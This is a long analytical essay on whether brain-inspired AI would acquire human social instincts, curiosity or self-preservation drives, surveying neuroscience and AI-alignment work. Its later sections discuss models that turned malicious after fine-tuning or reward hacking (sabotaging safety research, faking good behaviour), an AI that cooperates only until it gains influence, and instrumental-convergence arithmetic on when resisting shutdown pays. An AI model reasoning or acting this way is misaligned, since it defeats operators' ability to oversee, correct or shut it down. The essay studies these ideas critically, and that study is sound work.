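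Studies of mice have begun to identify candidate circuits for social instincts, and Marblestone points to two recent results. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant, so a lonely mouse seeks company and interacts more when it finds some. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a circuit that combines a mouse's internal state with social contact to control mating. Chen and Macosko cite some evidence in humans, from patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors electrically stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus.

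These findings support the claim that social feelings depend on the Steering Subsystem, but researchers have made less progress on how learned concepts trigger those feelings. A mouse can detect company by smell and touch, and inborn circuits can receive those signals directly. People, however, can feel lonely in a crowd and cheer up when they get a text message, so learned concepts must also affect how they feel. Stimulating a circuit with an electrode can produce shame, but it doesn't show how a friend's disappointment normally activates that circuit.

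Research on social circuits is also slow for practical reasons. The hypothalamus is small and lies deep in the brain, where ordinary scans show little detail. Byrnes estimates that research on how the cortex models the world receives orders of magnitude more effort than research on social circuits. Marblestone thinks testing Byrnes's theory properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. AI developers could therefore reproduce the cortex's learning method before anyone understands the drives that direct it in humans.

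### Whether anyone would try

An AI can lack a drive that is easy to build because nobody wants it. A programmer could give a robot a fear of spiders by connecting a spider detector to a penalty, but few customers would pay for it. By contrast, plenty of people would like AIs to have compassion, but nobody knows how to build it.

Byrnes argues that developers who care mainly about capability can leave out the social instincts. Psychopaths, autistic people and a patient known as S.M., whose amygdala is missing, can all be generally intelligent despite having very different social drives. He adds that everyone would call an AI an AGI if it could do everything a high-functioning sociopath can do. In *Two paths forward*, he also expects competition to create pressure to replace generous AIs with selfish ones, much as a firm might replace a manager who kept giving discounts.

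The human cases show that people can be intelligent with very unusual social instincts, but not that they could be intelligent with none. Byrnes notes that sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than toys, so they evidently keep some social drives. They also grow up among people with ordinary instincts, who teach them language and much else.

Developers have goals besides capability, as LeCun's plan to build in empathy shows. Companies already train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns which kinds of answers people prefer and rewards the model for producing them. This rewards the model for pleasing people without copying the human circuit behind the wish to be liked. Firms have a commercial reason to continue this training because it makes their products more popular. They have much less reason to pay for research on a drive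 that would make an AI kind even when no customer was watching.

Chen and Macosko think AI may be hard to align partly because its objectives are so sparse compared with the many opposing drives that evolution built into animals. If developers came to share that view, they might fund the research Byrnes wants, and the social instincts would be missing only until that research was done.

### Findings that would count against the forecast

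The claim that the cortex learns from scratch would be hard to defend if the cortex handled a social situation correctly without any relevant experience. Researchers could raise animals that had never seen a member of their own species, then disable the visual centres of the brainstem. If neurons in the cortex still recognised a member of the species at first sight and guided a suitable response, Byrnes could not explain the result by learning or by the brainstem.

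A team could refute the claim that social instincts are hard to copy by working out the computation behind one of them from brain data, writing it into a learning agent's reward function and seeing the drive develop. Friendly behaviour would be weak evidence, because an agent can pick that up from human writing. A better test would be to see whether an agent that had no such writing to imitate responded to being liked in forms it had never met before, as Hana did when she heard about Leo second-hand. A serious, well-funded attempt by a leading AI company would be enough to prove Byrnes wrong about whether anyone will try.

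His forecast would need revision if a brain-inspired system went from complete ignorance to human competence with no inborn drive to explore. It would also need revision if systems with curiosity and an interest in human speech kept stalling well short of that level until somebody added a desire for company or approval. General intelligence would then need social instincts too, and developers would have the same reason to copy them as to copy curiosity.

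## The view that humanlike intelligence needs social drives and an upbringing

Byrnes expects developers to leave out the social instincts because an AI can become generally intelligent without them. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly suggested that a brain-inspired AI might instead need drives towards social contact for its cognitive abilities to develop at all. If they are right, builders who want a capable machine will have to copy some of these drives, and can then use them to make the machine friendly.

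### Reasoning from human psychology

Drexler warns against anthropomorphizing any AI, but Jilk and colleagues make an exception for AI that copies the brain's essential computations. Engineers would design it from models of human thought, so what psychologists know about people would be evidence about the machine. No design offers the proofs that Bostrom hoped for, but the builders of a brainlike AI could at least compare it with people.

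How far the comparison holds depends on what the engineers copy. Research on human jealousy would be a poor guide to a machine that combines a copied cortex with a reward for its bank balance. Jilk and colleagues could reply that such a machine might never become intelligent. They argue that basic drives operate before a child has any concepts or words, and shape what the child goes on to learn. This conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant mind with no interest in other people may be possible in principle, but a brainlike learner might be unable to develop into one.

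They propose giving the AI drives to care for others, to cooperate and to belong. They say its drives should fade once satisfied, as hunger does, so that it has less reason to pursue anything without limit. They also say it should grow up among varied people who treat it well and set good examples. Two such AIs would have some reason to seek each other's company, even when neither needed the other's help.

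Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, also argues that general intelligence requires inner drives, but the ones he calls indispensable are curiosity, exploration, self-preservation, and the wish to learn and to achieve one's goals. He counts the desire for social approval among the complex drives that humans have built on top of these, so his argument gives little support to the claim that social drives are necessary.

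### How an upbringing could last

Parents hope their children will keep good habits when no one is supervising them. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2019), describe how this could happen through secondary reinforcement, the process that makes money rewarding. For example, a Christian who helps the poor in the hope of heaven may lose their faith but still want to help, because they have come to value helping for its own sake.

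The same mechanism leads people to collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry. Herd and colleagues call such changes motivation drift. Designers could prevent it by fixing the AI's goals permanently, but the AI's understanding of those goals could still change as it learned. An AI with the fixed goal of making people happy might begin with conventional kindness and later decide that forcing heroin on them works better. Herd and colleagues therefore conclude that imitating human motivation "would be both easier and safer" than writing goals by hand. They admit that an AI with humanlike motivation might tamper with its own reward system, much as people take euphoric drugs.

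### Raising a machine like a child

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that programmers build a machine resembling a child's mind and then educate it. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) quotes his hope that there was "so little mechanism in the child brain" that it would be easy to program.

Jilk, in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, argues for a machine that resembles the human mind throughout and grows up in a caring environment. He calls this a "devil you know" strategy because humanity has raised children for millennia and studied their development for a century, but has no experience of bringing up an alien mind. Jilk admits that nobody could know what goals the machine would have as an adult, just as parents can't know this about their children. He hopes that one lasting goal would be to preserve humanity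 as the source of its culture. He also expects the machine to take some control over human institutions, which he would accept because he thinks nuclear war or engineered disease will otherwise destroy us.

One commenter objected that even small errors in copying the human mind would make the copy much less safe. A mind very close to the human one could still be paranoid, and it would produce delusions far faster than any person. Institutions cope with paranoid people partly because saner colleagues outnumber them.

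Byrnes's main objection is that an upbringing can't supply the instincts that make it work. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in loving homes, and some of these attempts ended in severe injuries. *Two paths forward* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that children respond to kind parents by growing up kind because evolution built that response into them. A programmer would have to build it into a machine. Byrnes acknowledges that the 2017 paper avoids this mistake, since it proposes installing social drives before raising the AI. He thinks a loving family would probably work at that stage, though it might not be necessary.

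Raising an AI in a human family would also be slow. If a brainlike AI ran a thousand times faster than a person, it could go through 20 years of experience in about a week, but 5,000 hours of live conversation with its family would take 30 weeks, even without breaks. A rival who skipped the family could train many AIs in that time. Byrnes suggests that an AI could learn mostly from sped-up videos, and he notes that in many cultures children learn more by watching adults than through deliberate teaching.

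He also doubts that the effects of an upbringing last long. Grown children who move to a distant city often abandon what their parents taught them. An AI that kept learning would likewise settle into whatever suited its reward function and its new surroundings. Its childhood would matter more if it soon took irreversible actions or rewrote its own code to lock in what it wanted at the time.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends loosening control over an AI gradually, as parents do with a teenager, and giving it more influence as it proves cooperative. This approach works only if cooperation under supervision is a sign of lasting motives. An AI without social instincts could cooperate until it had the influence it wanted and then stop.

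### Cannell's selfish beginner

Jacob Cannell also expects AI to be humanlike and to need a childhood, but in his plan the social drives come late. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he argues that engineers keep rediscovering the brain's methods because those methods are nearly as efficient as physics allows. An AI built this way would differ from us mainly in its experience, and that experience would also be human, because the AI would learn our languages and absorb our culture.

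Cannell's AI would start out selfish. It would learn by seeking empowerment, which roughly means how much its actions can affect what it later observes. To predict the people and other AIs around it, it would have to work out what they wanted. Engineers would then connect its model of what those others wanted to its own motivation, so that by adulthood it would want to empower them.

Making that connection is Byrnes's symbol grounding problem. Cannell proposes a detector like the gosling's crude inborn one, but engineers would not have to design it themselves. They could raise a first generation of agents, search their networks for the circuits that represent other agents' wishes, and copy those circuits into the next generation as detectors.

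He proposes to test the results in simulated worlds whose inhabitants don't know they are in a simulation. In one scenario, the agent that wins supreme power must choose between ruling alone forever and dying to revive everyone else. The designers would have to keep out religions that promise judgement after death, because a selfish believer would also choose the sacrifice. However, an agent that passed would have shown concern for its fellow agents, not necessarily for humans.

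If Cannell's plan worked, intelligence would not require social drives, because the agent would do most of its learning without them. The plan is weakest at the handover, because a selfish agent clever enough to understand other minds might also see that the change would end its pursuit of its own goals, and would then have a reason to resist it. Cannell calls the balance tricky and relies on repeated testing to get it right.

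### Evidence from children

Joint attention, in which two people knowingly attend to the same thing, makes words easier to learn. When a parent says "dog", the word could mean the animal, its tail or its barking, and a child who follows the parent's gaze has fewer possibilities to consider. *Less is More* (2025) argues that learning to talk depends heavily on a child's social surroundings, and that artificial agents could benefit from similar help.

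A well-known experiment suggests that live company helps infants learn speech sounds. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003), Mandarin speakers read to and played with nine-month-old American infants over twelve sessions. The infants learned to tell apart two Mandarin sounds that English doesn't use. Other infants received the same material as video or audio recordings and showed no sign of learning.

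Severe deprivation does lasting harm. In *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (2007), Nelson, Zeanah, Fox and colleagues followed 136 young children from Romanian institutions, after placing about half of them, chosen at random, with foster families. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the others and 109 for local children who had always lived with their families. Because the assignment was random, the difference between the first two groups is good evidence that family care helps intelligence develop.

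The harm seen in children raised in institutions isn't evidence that humanlike intelligence needs social drives. These children presumably had ordinary social drives but too few people to respond to them. They also had less stimulation of every kind. Deprivation might even do more harm to a child who craves affection than to a learner with no such craving.

People with unusual social motivation are a more direct test. Byrnes cites autistic people as evidence that such people can be highly intelligent, and some autistic people also learn language in unusual ways. Kissine and colleagues (2019) described autistic children in Tunisia who spoke formal Arabic, apparently picked up from television, instead of their families' dialect. So live interaction may not be essential for every learner. But the test is imperfect, because many autistic people want company even when they avoid eye contact, and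 like the sociopaths Byrnes mentions, they grow up among people who talk to them.

Researchers can expose a machine to a child's surroundings without giving it a child's social drives. For *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (2024), Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake trained a neural network on 61 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera on one child's head. The network had no social drive, but it learned to match many words to the right objects. It may still have benefited from the child's drives, because he chose where to look and his parents talked about what interested him.

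The evidence shows that social drives help human infants learn from people, but not that every intelligent learner needs them. Language models learned language from enormous amounts of text without social drives, so the claim that such drives are necessary fails, at least for language. A robot that had to learn from as little speech as a child hears might still need them.

### Herd's change of mind

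Herd no longer supports the paper's optimism. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), he writes that he still endorses much of the paper's logic, but that he only half believed its hopeful conclusions at the time and accepted them as a compromise with his co-authors. In the comments, he says the approach is no longer adequate for making even a fairly humanlike AI safe.

His first reason, for which he cites Byrnes, is that such an AI probably won't have human prosocial instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. Research could remove this obstacle, so it is more a reason not to rely on the plan than a reason to reject it.

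The second reason applies even to a perfect copy. Herd argues that humans behave well only within a particular society, which an AGI would not share. People depend on neighbours of roughly equal strength, who can punish or abandon them. Even so, ordinary people have taken part in slavery and genocide, sometimes because they feared for their families if they refused. An AI that could copy itself and outthink the police would face fewer restraints than any human. In 2019, Herd and his co-authors had guessed that most people, given nearly unlimited power, would use it to improve other people's lives.

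Byrnes offers a partial answer in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AIs probably can too. But humans have made moral progress while keeping one another in check, so a humanlike AI might need rivals of similar power as well as humanlike drives.

### Dispositions learned from text

Language models can pick up much from people without having human drives copied into them. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran, Harmon-Jones and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then to evaluate him. Its evaluations shifted towards the position it had just argued, and shifted further when the researchers gave it an apparent choice of which essay to write. People do the same, and psychologists usually explain this by a need to see oneself as consistent,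 which nobody had built into GPT-4o.

AI models can also inherit human tendencies in distorted form. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that models were more willing than people to make sacrifices for the common good. The models also had a stronger preference for doing nothing, even when acting would produce a better result. The researchers traced these exaggerated biases to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

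Later training can easily change learned dispositions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. On Byrnes's account, a language model lacks the circuit that makes other people's suffering unpleasant to a compassionate person and keeps pulling that person back to kindness after they pick up a bad habit.

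Rewards can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks that rewarded it for passing tests. The model then began to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but behaved much less maliciously elsewhere. The likely explanation is that human writing had taught the model to associate cheating with bad character, and permission weakened that association.

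The models in these studies learned to imitate people before they were trained with rewards, so the studies are a poor guide to a brain-inspired AI that learns mainly by reward. Such an AI could treat the same books as information about humans. It would learn that people value kindness, and it would be kind when that led to reward. To inherit people's disposition to be kind, it would need a reason to imitate them, such as a drive to be like those it admired.

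Some researchers want to make learned values harder to dislodge. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposes building values in from the start of training, so deeply that a model couldn't function without them. In response to Hinton's call for nurturing instincts, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proposes a form of care that a network learns while it is being raised and that its own rewards can't change afterwards. Care learned this way would have some of the permanence of an inborn drive, but if the network learned to care about the wrong thing, that mistake would be permanent too.

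## The view that drives follow from prediction and self-maintenance

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that some drives come from the same process by which a brain predicts its sensations and keeps its body alive. If he is right, an AI that copied this process would be curious, and perhaps protective of itself, even if its builders didn't add those drives by copying circuits such as those in the hypothalamus, writing a reward by hand or shaping its upbringing.

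### Prediction and surprise

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and learns from its errors. Someone who lifts an empty kettle they believed was full raises it too fast, and the error corrects the belief. Friston's version, active inference, adds that an agent can also remove an error by acting to make the prediction come true. *Conscious experience and emotion* describes how he and the neuroscientist Anil Seth apply this to the body. In their account, the brain's predictions serve as set points, and when signals from the body differ from them, the error triggers the nerves that bring the body back to those set points.

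The theory measures such errors as surprise, −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the agent's model assigns to the observation o. An observation with a probability of 1 has a surprise of 0, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of about 4.6. An agent usually can't calculate surprise exactly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it observes. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* explains that the agent instead minimises free energy, which is easier to calculate and never smaller than the surprise.

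*Answering Schrödinger's question* (Ramstead, Badcock and Friston, 2018) extends the idea from brains to living things in general and their ability to avoid decay. A human body's core temperature is nearly always close to 37 °C. A core temperature of 30 °C is therefore very surprising in the statistical sense, even if the person expected to get that cold. On this view, the wish for warmth is a prediction of being warm, and the brain acts to make that prediction true instead of revising it.

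### How an agent decides whether to look

An agent can't know the surprise of observations it hasn't made yet, so it scores each plan by its expected free energy, G. The usual formula, which appears in *Mind Dreamer* (2026), is

G = −E[ln p(o)] − I(s; o)

Here p(o) is a preferred probability, which is high for outcomes the agent favours, regardless of how likely the plan is to produce them. E means an average over the outcomes the plan might produce, so the first term measures how far the plan is expected to fall short of what the agent prefers. I(s; o) is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects to learn from its observations about s, the hidden state of the world. The agent favours the plan with the lowest G.

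Both terms are in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. Suppose a robot that prefers to stay dry doesn't know whether the object under a tarpaulin across the yard is a barrel or a crate, and considers them equally likely. If it stays in the shed, the outcome has a preferred probability of 0.5, which gives a penalty of −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats, and the robot learns nothing. If it goes out in the rain, the outcome has a preferred probability of only 0.3, which gives a penalty of 1.20. But looking under the tarpaulin also removes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of uncertainty, which reduces the penalty to 0.51. This is lower than the penalty for staying, so the robot goes to look. Once it knows the answer, a second look would carry the full penalty of 1.20, so it stays in the shed.

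The robot uses resources to find something out even if the answer will never be useful. Machine learning researchers usually produce such behaviour by adding a separate curiosity bonus to the reward, but here it comes from the same formula as everything else the robot does.

Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, tested the expected free energy formula on four simulated control problems that gave a reward only at the goal. Their agent had to learn from scratch how each machine worked. In its tenth attempt it kept a pendulum upright 75% of the time and balanced a pole on a moving cart 89% of the time, better than the established methods they compared it with. When they removed the information terms, it failed to reach the goal in its tenth attempt on three of the four problems, although random movements did reach it. An agent that has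 never found the goal rates its plans about equally, so without curiosity it has no reason to look for the goal. As the full agent learned, it expected to gain less information, and its preferences came to determine what it did.

The amount of curiosity still depends on how strong the designer makes the preferences. Nuijten and de Vries point out that stronger preferences weigh against exploration. If the robot minded the rain and its other discomforts twice as much, the penalty would be 1.39 for staying and 2.41 − 0.69, or about 1.71, for looking, so it would never find out what was under the tarpaulin. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) finds that the information term approximates the behaviour of an ideal reward-maximising planner, which would gather information whenever it was likely to lead to enough extra reward. Some of the curiosity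 in active inference may therefore be good planning, which a reinforcement learner could have too.

### Reward as a return to a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from reinforcement learning and derive the reward signal from the state of the body. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions, such as temperature and blood sugar, within a range that supports life. They let D stand for the distance between the body's present state and its set point, and define the reward for an outcome as the amount by which it reduces that distance:

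r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a meal adds 20. If an animal is at 60, the meal raises it to 80 and reduces its distance from the set point from 40 to 20, so the reward is +20. If the animal is at 95, the same meal raises it to 115 and increases the distance from 5 to 15, so the reward is −10.

Their general formula covers several needs at once:

D = (Σ|hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

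Here hᵢ is the present level of need i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m determine how heavily large deficits count. If n is 4 and m is 2, then D for a single need is the square of the deficit. The meal's reward is now 1,200 at level 60 but only 400 at level 80, so food is more rewarding to the hungrier animal. A deficit in one need also reduces the reward for meeting another. If the animal at level 80 is also 40 units short of water, the meal's reward falls to about 49. This effect fits the finding that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

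The scheme also gives animals a reason to discount later rewards. Without discounting, gains and losses would cancel out, and the total reward would depend only on the animal's starting and final states. An animal that nearly starved before recovering would earn as much reward as one that ate at once. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set point, with early deviations counting more than later ones.

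An animal can't wait for digestion to learn how nourishing a meal was, so they suggest that it uses taste as an estimate. In an older experiment that they simulate, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Saccharin causes the opposite error because it tastes nourishing but isn't. A machine with a copy of hunger would depend on its gauges in the same way, and might learn to seek a high battery reading instead of a full battery.

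Two robots built on this scheme could often share a charger peacefully. If one is at 95 and the other at 60, the first would lose 10 by taking the next 20 units, so it leaves them to the second. But neither robot values the other's charge, so if both are at 60, each gains 20 by taking the units and nothing by leaving them.

### Why a self-maintaining agent might have feelings

Few people would say that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, feels hungry when its battery is low. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) compares a low battery to hunger, but also notes that a Roomba already restores its own internal balance when it drives back to its charging station.

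In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio propose building soft-bodied robots that regulate themselves as organisms do. They think such robots might acquire a source of motivation akin to feeling, and might also cope better with unfamiliar surroundings. They criticize AI researchers for treating intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. A living thing has an overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself, and in creatures with minds, feelings express how well the body is doing.

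In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), the neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues that feeling is the most basic form of consciousness and arises in the upper brainstem. On his account, a drop in expected uncertainty feels pleasant and a rise feels unpleasant. Small injuries to the core of the brainstem can cause coma, but children born with almost no cortex are awake and responsive. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, whom Solms quotes at length, spent a week with five families of such children and saw the children laugh, cry and show preferences for particular toys and tunes.

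Byrnes assigns the brainstem to the Steering Subsystem, so he and Solms would both expect a copied cortex to lack motives. Solms would expect it to lack feelings too. The children's reactions are good evidence that the brainstem can produce emotional behaviour, but weaker evidence about what the children experience.

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, explain why feelings might have evolved. Reflexes handle ordinary problems, such as keeping blood gases balanced. In a burning building, breathing no longer helps, and an animal has to improvise. If its feeling of suffocation grows or eases as it tries different escape routes, it can tell before it dies whether a route is working.

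Solms and colleagues add that an animal must keep its needs distinct. If it is 8 out of 10 too hot and 8 out of 10 short of air, it can't treat these as 16 out of 20 of a general need, because it would suffocate if it dealt only with the heat. They accept that an agent must eventually compare its plans by a single number, so they need not reject Keramati and Gutkin's approach of combining all needs into one distance. They require only that the agent calculate the number from a model in which the needs remain separate.

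Other theorists doubt that feeling has anything to do with self-maintenance. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) outlines the view of computational functionalists, who hold that the right information processing could make a system conscious even if it had no body to look after. The dispute matters a great deal for the moral status of machines, but much less for how they would treat one another. If a robot's need for power makes it occupy the only charger, the next robot can't charge, whether or not the first one feels anything.

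### Artificial agents with needs

Solms and colleagues have built a simulated agent with three separate needs. It has to infer the state of its simulated body from limited signals. At each moment it judges which need is most pressing, given its other needs and the opportunities nearby, and chooses the actions that make it most confident of surviving.

They predict that the agent could develop something like an addiction, because the signals can mislead it. Zebrafish return to places where experimenters have given them drugs, although the drugs meet no bodily need. The agent should likewise keep returning to a place where the cues once signalled relief, until its real need grows too large to miss. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers who study animal and artificial consciousness chose this kind of behaviour as the most compelling sign that a non-human agent is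 conscious.

The prediction is plausible, but they don't report a run that confirms it. They also concede that a machine with a faulty fuel sensor could behave the same way without feeling anything. They answer the complaint that they would merely have hijacked a reward signal by saying that human addiction can be described that way too. They think the evidence lies in the mechanism, especially the gap between the agent's actual condition and its uncertain beliefs about it.

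*Need is All You Need* (2022), which builds on a sketch by Man and Damasio, describes a test of whether needs are useful to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier's own condition depended on the inputs it sorted, which was meant to help it adapt when the sorting rules changed.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, left out the reward signal. Small control programs, each with 20 adjustable numbers, took turns steering a simulated body around a virtual Petri dish. A program's remaining time ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When that time ran out, a mutated copy of a surviving program took over the body. No program could observe how long it had left.

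The programs nevertheless came to steer by the signal from the food. In the three runs, they kept the body near the food 68% to 86% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the best program that pushed steadily in one direction without using its senses. Shkolnikov then reversed the signal, so that food on the left seemed to be on the right. Populations that could no longer mutate steered away from the food and spent less than 1% of their time near it, while those still mutating recovered.

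In an easier version of the dish, the successful programs ignored the food signal and pushed constantly backwards, which happened to keep the body just inside the feeding area. Selection had favoured whatever lasted longest, even without the skill the experiment was meant to produce. The results also don't show that any single program tried to survive. The tendency to stay near food developed across many short-lived programs, none of which had any information about its own end.

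### The dark room

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that perception and action can't be only about reducing surprise, because people would then want to sit in a dark, quiet room where nothing ever happens, and such a life has limited appeal. A review of the book *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes his objection.

Supporters of the theory reply that surprise always depends on the agent's model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, evolution has given animals inborn expectations, such as having enough water and blood sugar. A person who stayed in the dark room would soon violate these expectations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a human body doesn't expect a long stay in the dark, although a bat might be content there.

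The reply works, but it relies on expectations that function as drives. People leave the room because they are built to expect food and water, and the principle of minimising surprise doesn't determine those expectations. An AI without them might leave at first to gain information by exploring the rest of the building. Once it had learned what was there, it would have no more reason to go out again than the robot has to look under the tarpaulin a second time.

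### Who supplies the preferences

In most working systems the designer writes the expectations. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared four ways of writing them in agents that had to cross a grid of nine squares. When the designers specified a preferred square for every step, with nearly all the weight on that square, every agent reached the far corner from the eighth episode onwards. Agents given a preference only for where to end up succeeded less often, but they explored more and found all six shortest routes. Torresan and colleagues conclude that writing preferences amounts to designing a reward function, and that minimising free energy doesn't produce goals by itself.

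This also weakens the claim about self-maintenance. Nuijten and de Vries's agent is curious and prefers an upright pendulum, but it has no preference about its own condition. It might avoid breaking down to keep the pendulum up, but somebody would have to add a preference about its battery for it to preserve the battery for its own sake. Shkolnikov's dish shows that selection can partly replace a written preference, but even there the experimenter decided that food would prolong a program's life.

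Designers can let an agent learn some preferences instead of writing them all by hand. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) lists learning from the agent's own experience and from expert demonstrations. An agent could pick up social preferences by watching people, but it would then inherit them from those people, and prediction would only be how it learned them.

The theory can also describe social drives that are already present. *A World unto Itself* (2019), for example, explains human communication using "adaptive priors", which are expectations shaped by evolution. But a description in these terms isn't enough for an engineer to build the drive.

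Byrnes's symbol grounding problem remains an obstacle. Nuijten and de Vries attach preferences to observations, such as the position of the pendulum, rather than to their agent's internal model of the world, because the agent learns that model for itself and the model's parts have no fixed meaning. This is enough for a pendulum but not for compassion, because a photograph of a smiling person would satisfy a preference for observing smiles.

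Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2024), in *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, suggest that brain-inspired machines could be spared the unpleasant side of pain and still have pleasant feelings and empathy. If Solms is right about what feelings are for, a machine that never felt worse as its situation deteriorated would lack the signal that prompts an animal to try something else.

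### Care from shared vulnerability

Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that care for others could develop without a separate social drive. They begin with an agent that is part of the physical world, can be damaged, and will die unless it maintains itself. To survive for long, it should seek empowerment, meaning influence over its own future, as Cannell's selfish beginner does. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so it has a reason to protect those it depends on.

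They then argue that a vulnerable agent has no sharp boundary between itself and everything else, because it controls its own body imperfectly. If it treats whatever reliably moves as it plans as part of itself, it could come to include a dependable partner in what it maintains. The charging robots would then stop competing, because each would treat the other's low battery as partly its own.

This is a proposal for future experiments. Both steps make an agent's care for others depend on how useful or reliable they are. Cooperation may benefit agents that need each other in the long run, as Christov-Moore and colleagues expect, but an agent with enough power might not need anyone. The researchers hope to see such machines in eldercare. A confused and bedridden patient can do little for a robot's survival and may be hard to predict, so the robot would have less reason to care for that patient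 than for people who need less help.

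## The view that goals and competition bring some drives back

An AI could come to protect itself even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. It might work out that staying in operation serves its goals, or competition among minds that can be copied might favour those inclined to survive and spread. Both arguments apply regardless of how much of the brain engineers copy.

### Survival as a means

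*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses "drives" for "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The system derives these tendencies from its goals, so they are not inborn. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it would try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It would also steal resources and break into other machines to copy itself.

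In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) expects many intelligent agents to pursue five things as means to their goals: survival, stable goals, knowledge, better technology and more resources. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

Suppose an agent would earn one unit a day for 100 days, but its operators plan to shut it down at the end of day 50. The agent would lose 50 units, so it gains by preventing the shutdown if doing so takes fewer than 50. The units could be chess wins, paperclips or meals delivered to hungry people.

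This calculation assumes that the agent cares about outcomes over time, can affect whether the shutdown happens, and values nothing else that weighs against interfering. It also assumes that interfering will work. If the attempt had a one in ten chance of success, it would be worth at most 5 units. If failure meant shutdown on day 1, the agent would be risking 50 certain units for a chance of 100, so it would need better than even odds.

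### Where the argument weakens

An agent with a short task has little reason to survive for long. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a machine sent to fetch coffee needs to survive only until it has done so. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. This agent would be irrational to hoard resources or improve its own mind first, because that would delay the milk.

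Discounting future reward is a less reliable safeguard. If γ is 0.9, the 50 units of reward after the shutdown are worth about 0.05 on the morning of day 1, so the agent would give up almost no reward to protect them. By the morning of day 50 they are worth about 9. The agent therefore still resists shutdown, but starts late.

A goal that the agent can fully satisfy also weakens the argument. If the agent wants only 40 units, it has them by day 40 and loses nothing when the operators switch it off. Bostrom replies that an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might still gather resources without limit, because it could always count the paperclips again to be a little more certain. But this holds only if recounting uses up nothing the agent cares about. After a few counts, even a slight preference for saving electricity would stop it.

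The agent may also care about how it acts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, Byrnes notes that people care how the future turns out but also take pride in their principles, and some stick to them even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. If deceiving its operators would cause the agent 60 units' worth of shame, it would accept the shutdown.

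Omohundro doubts that engineers could stop a system from changing its own code by making it feel sick at the thought, since it might build a second program to do the work instead. This is a good objection when the aversion covers only one narrow kind of act. Pride is harder to get around, since a person who would be ashamed to lie would usually be ashamed to hire someone else to do it. But Byrnes counts pride among the social instincts that builders will leave out by default, so many of the AIs that needed this restraint would lack it.

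### What the theorems prove

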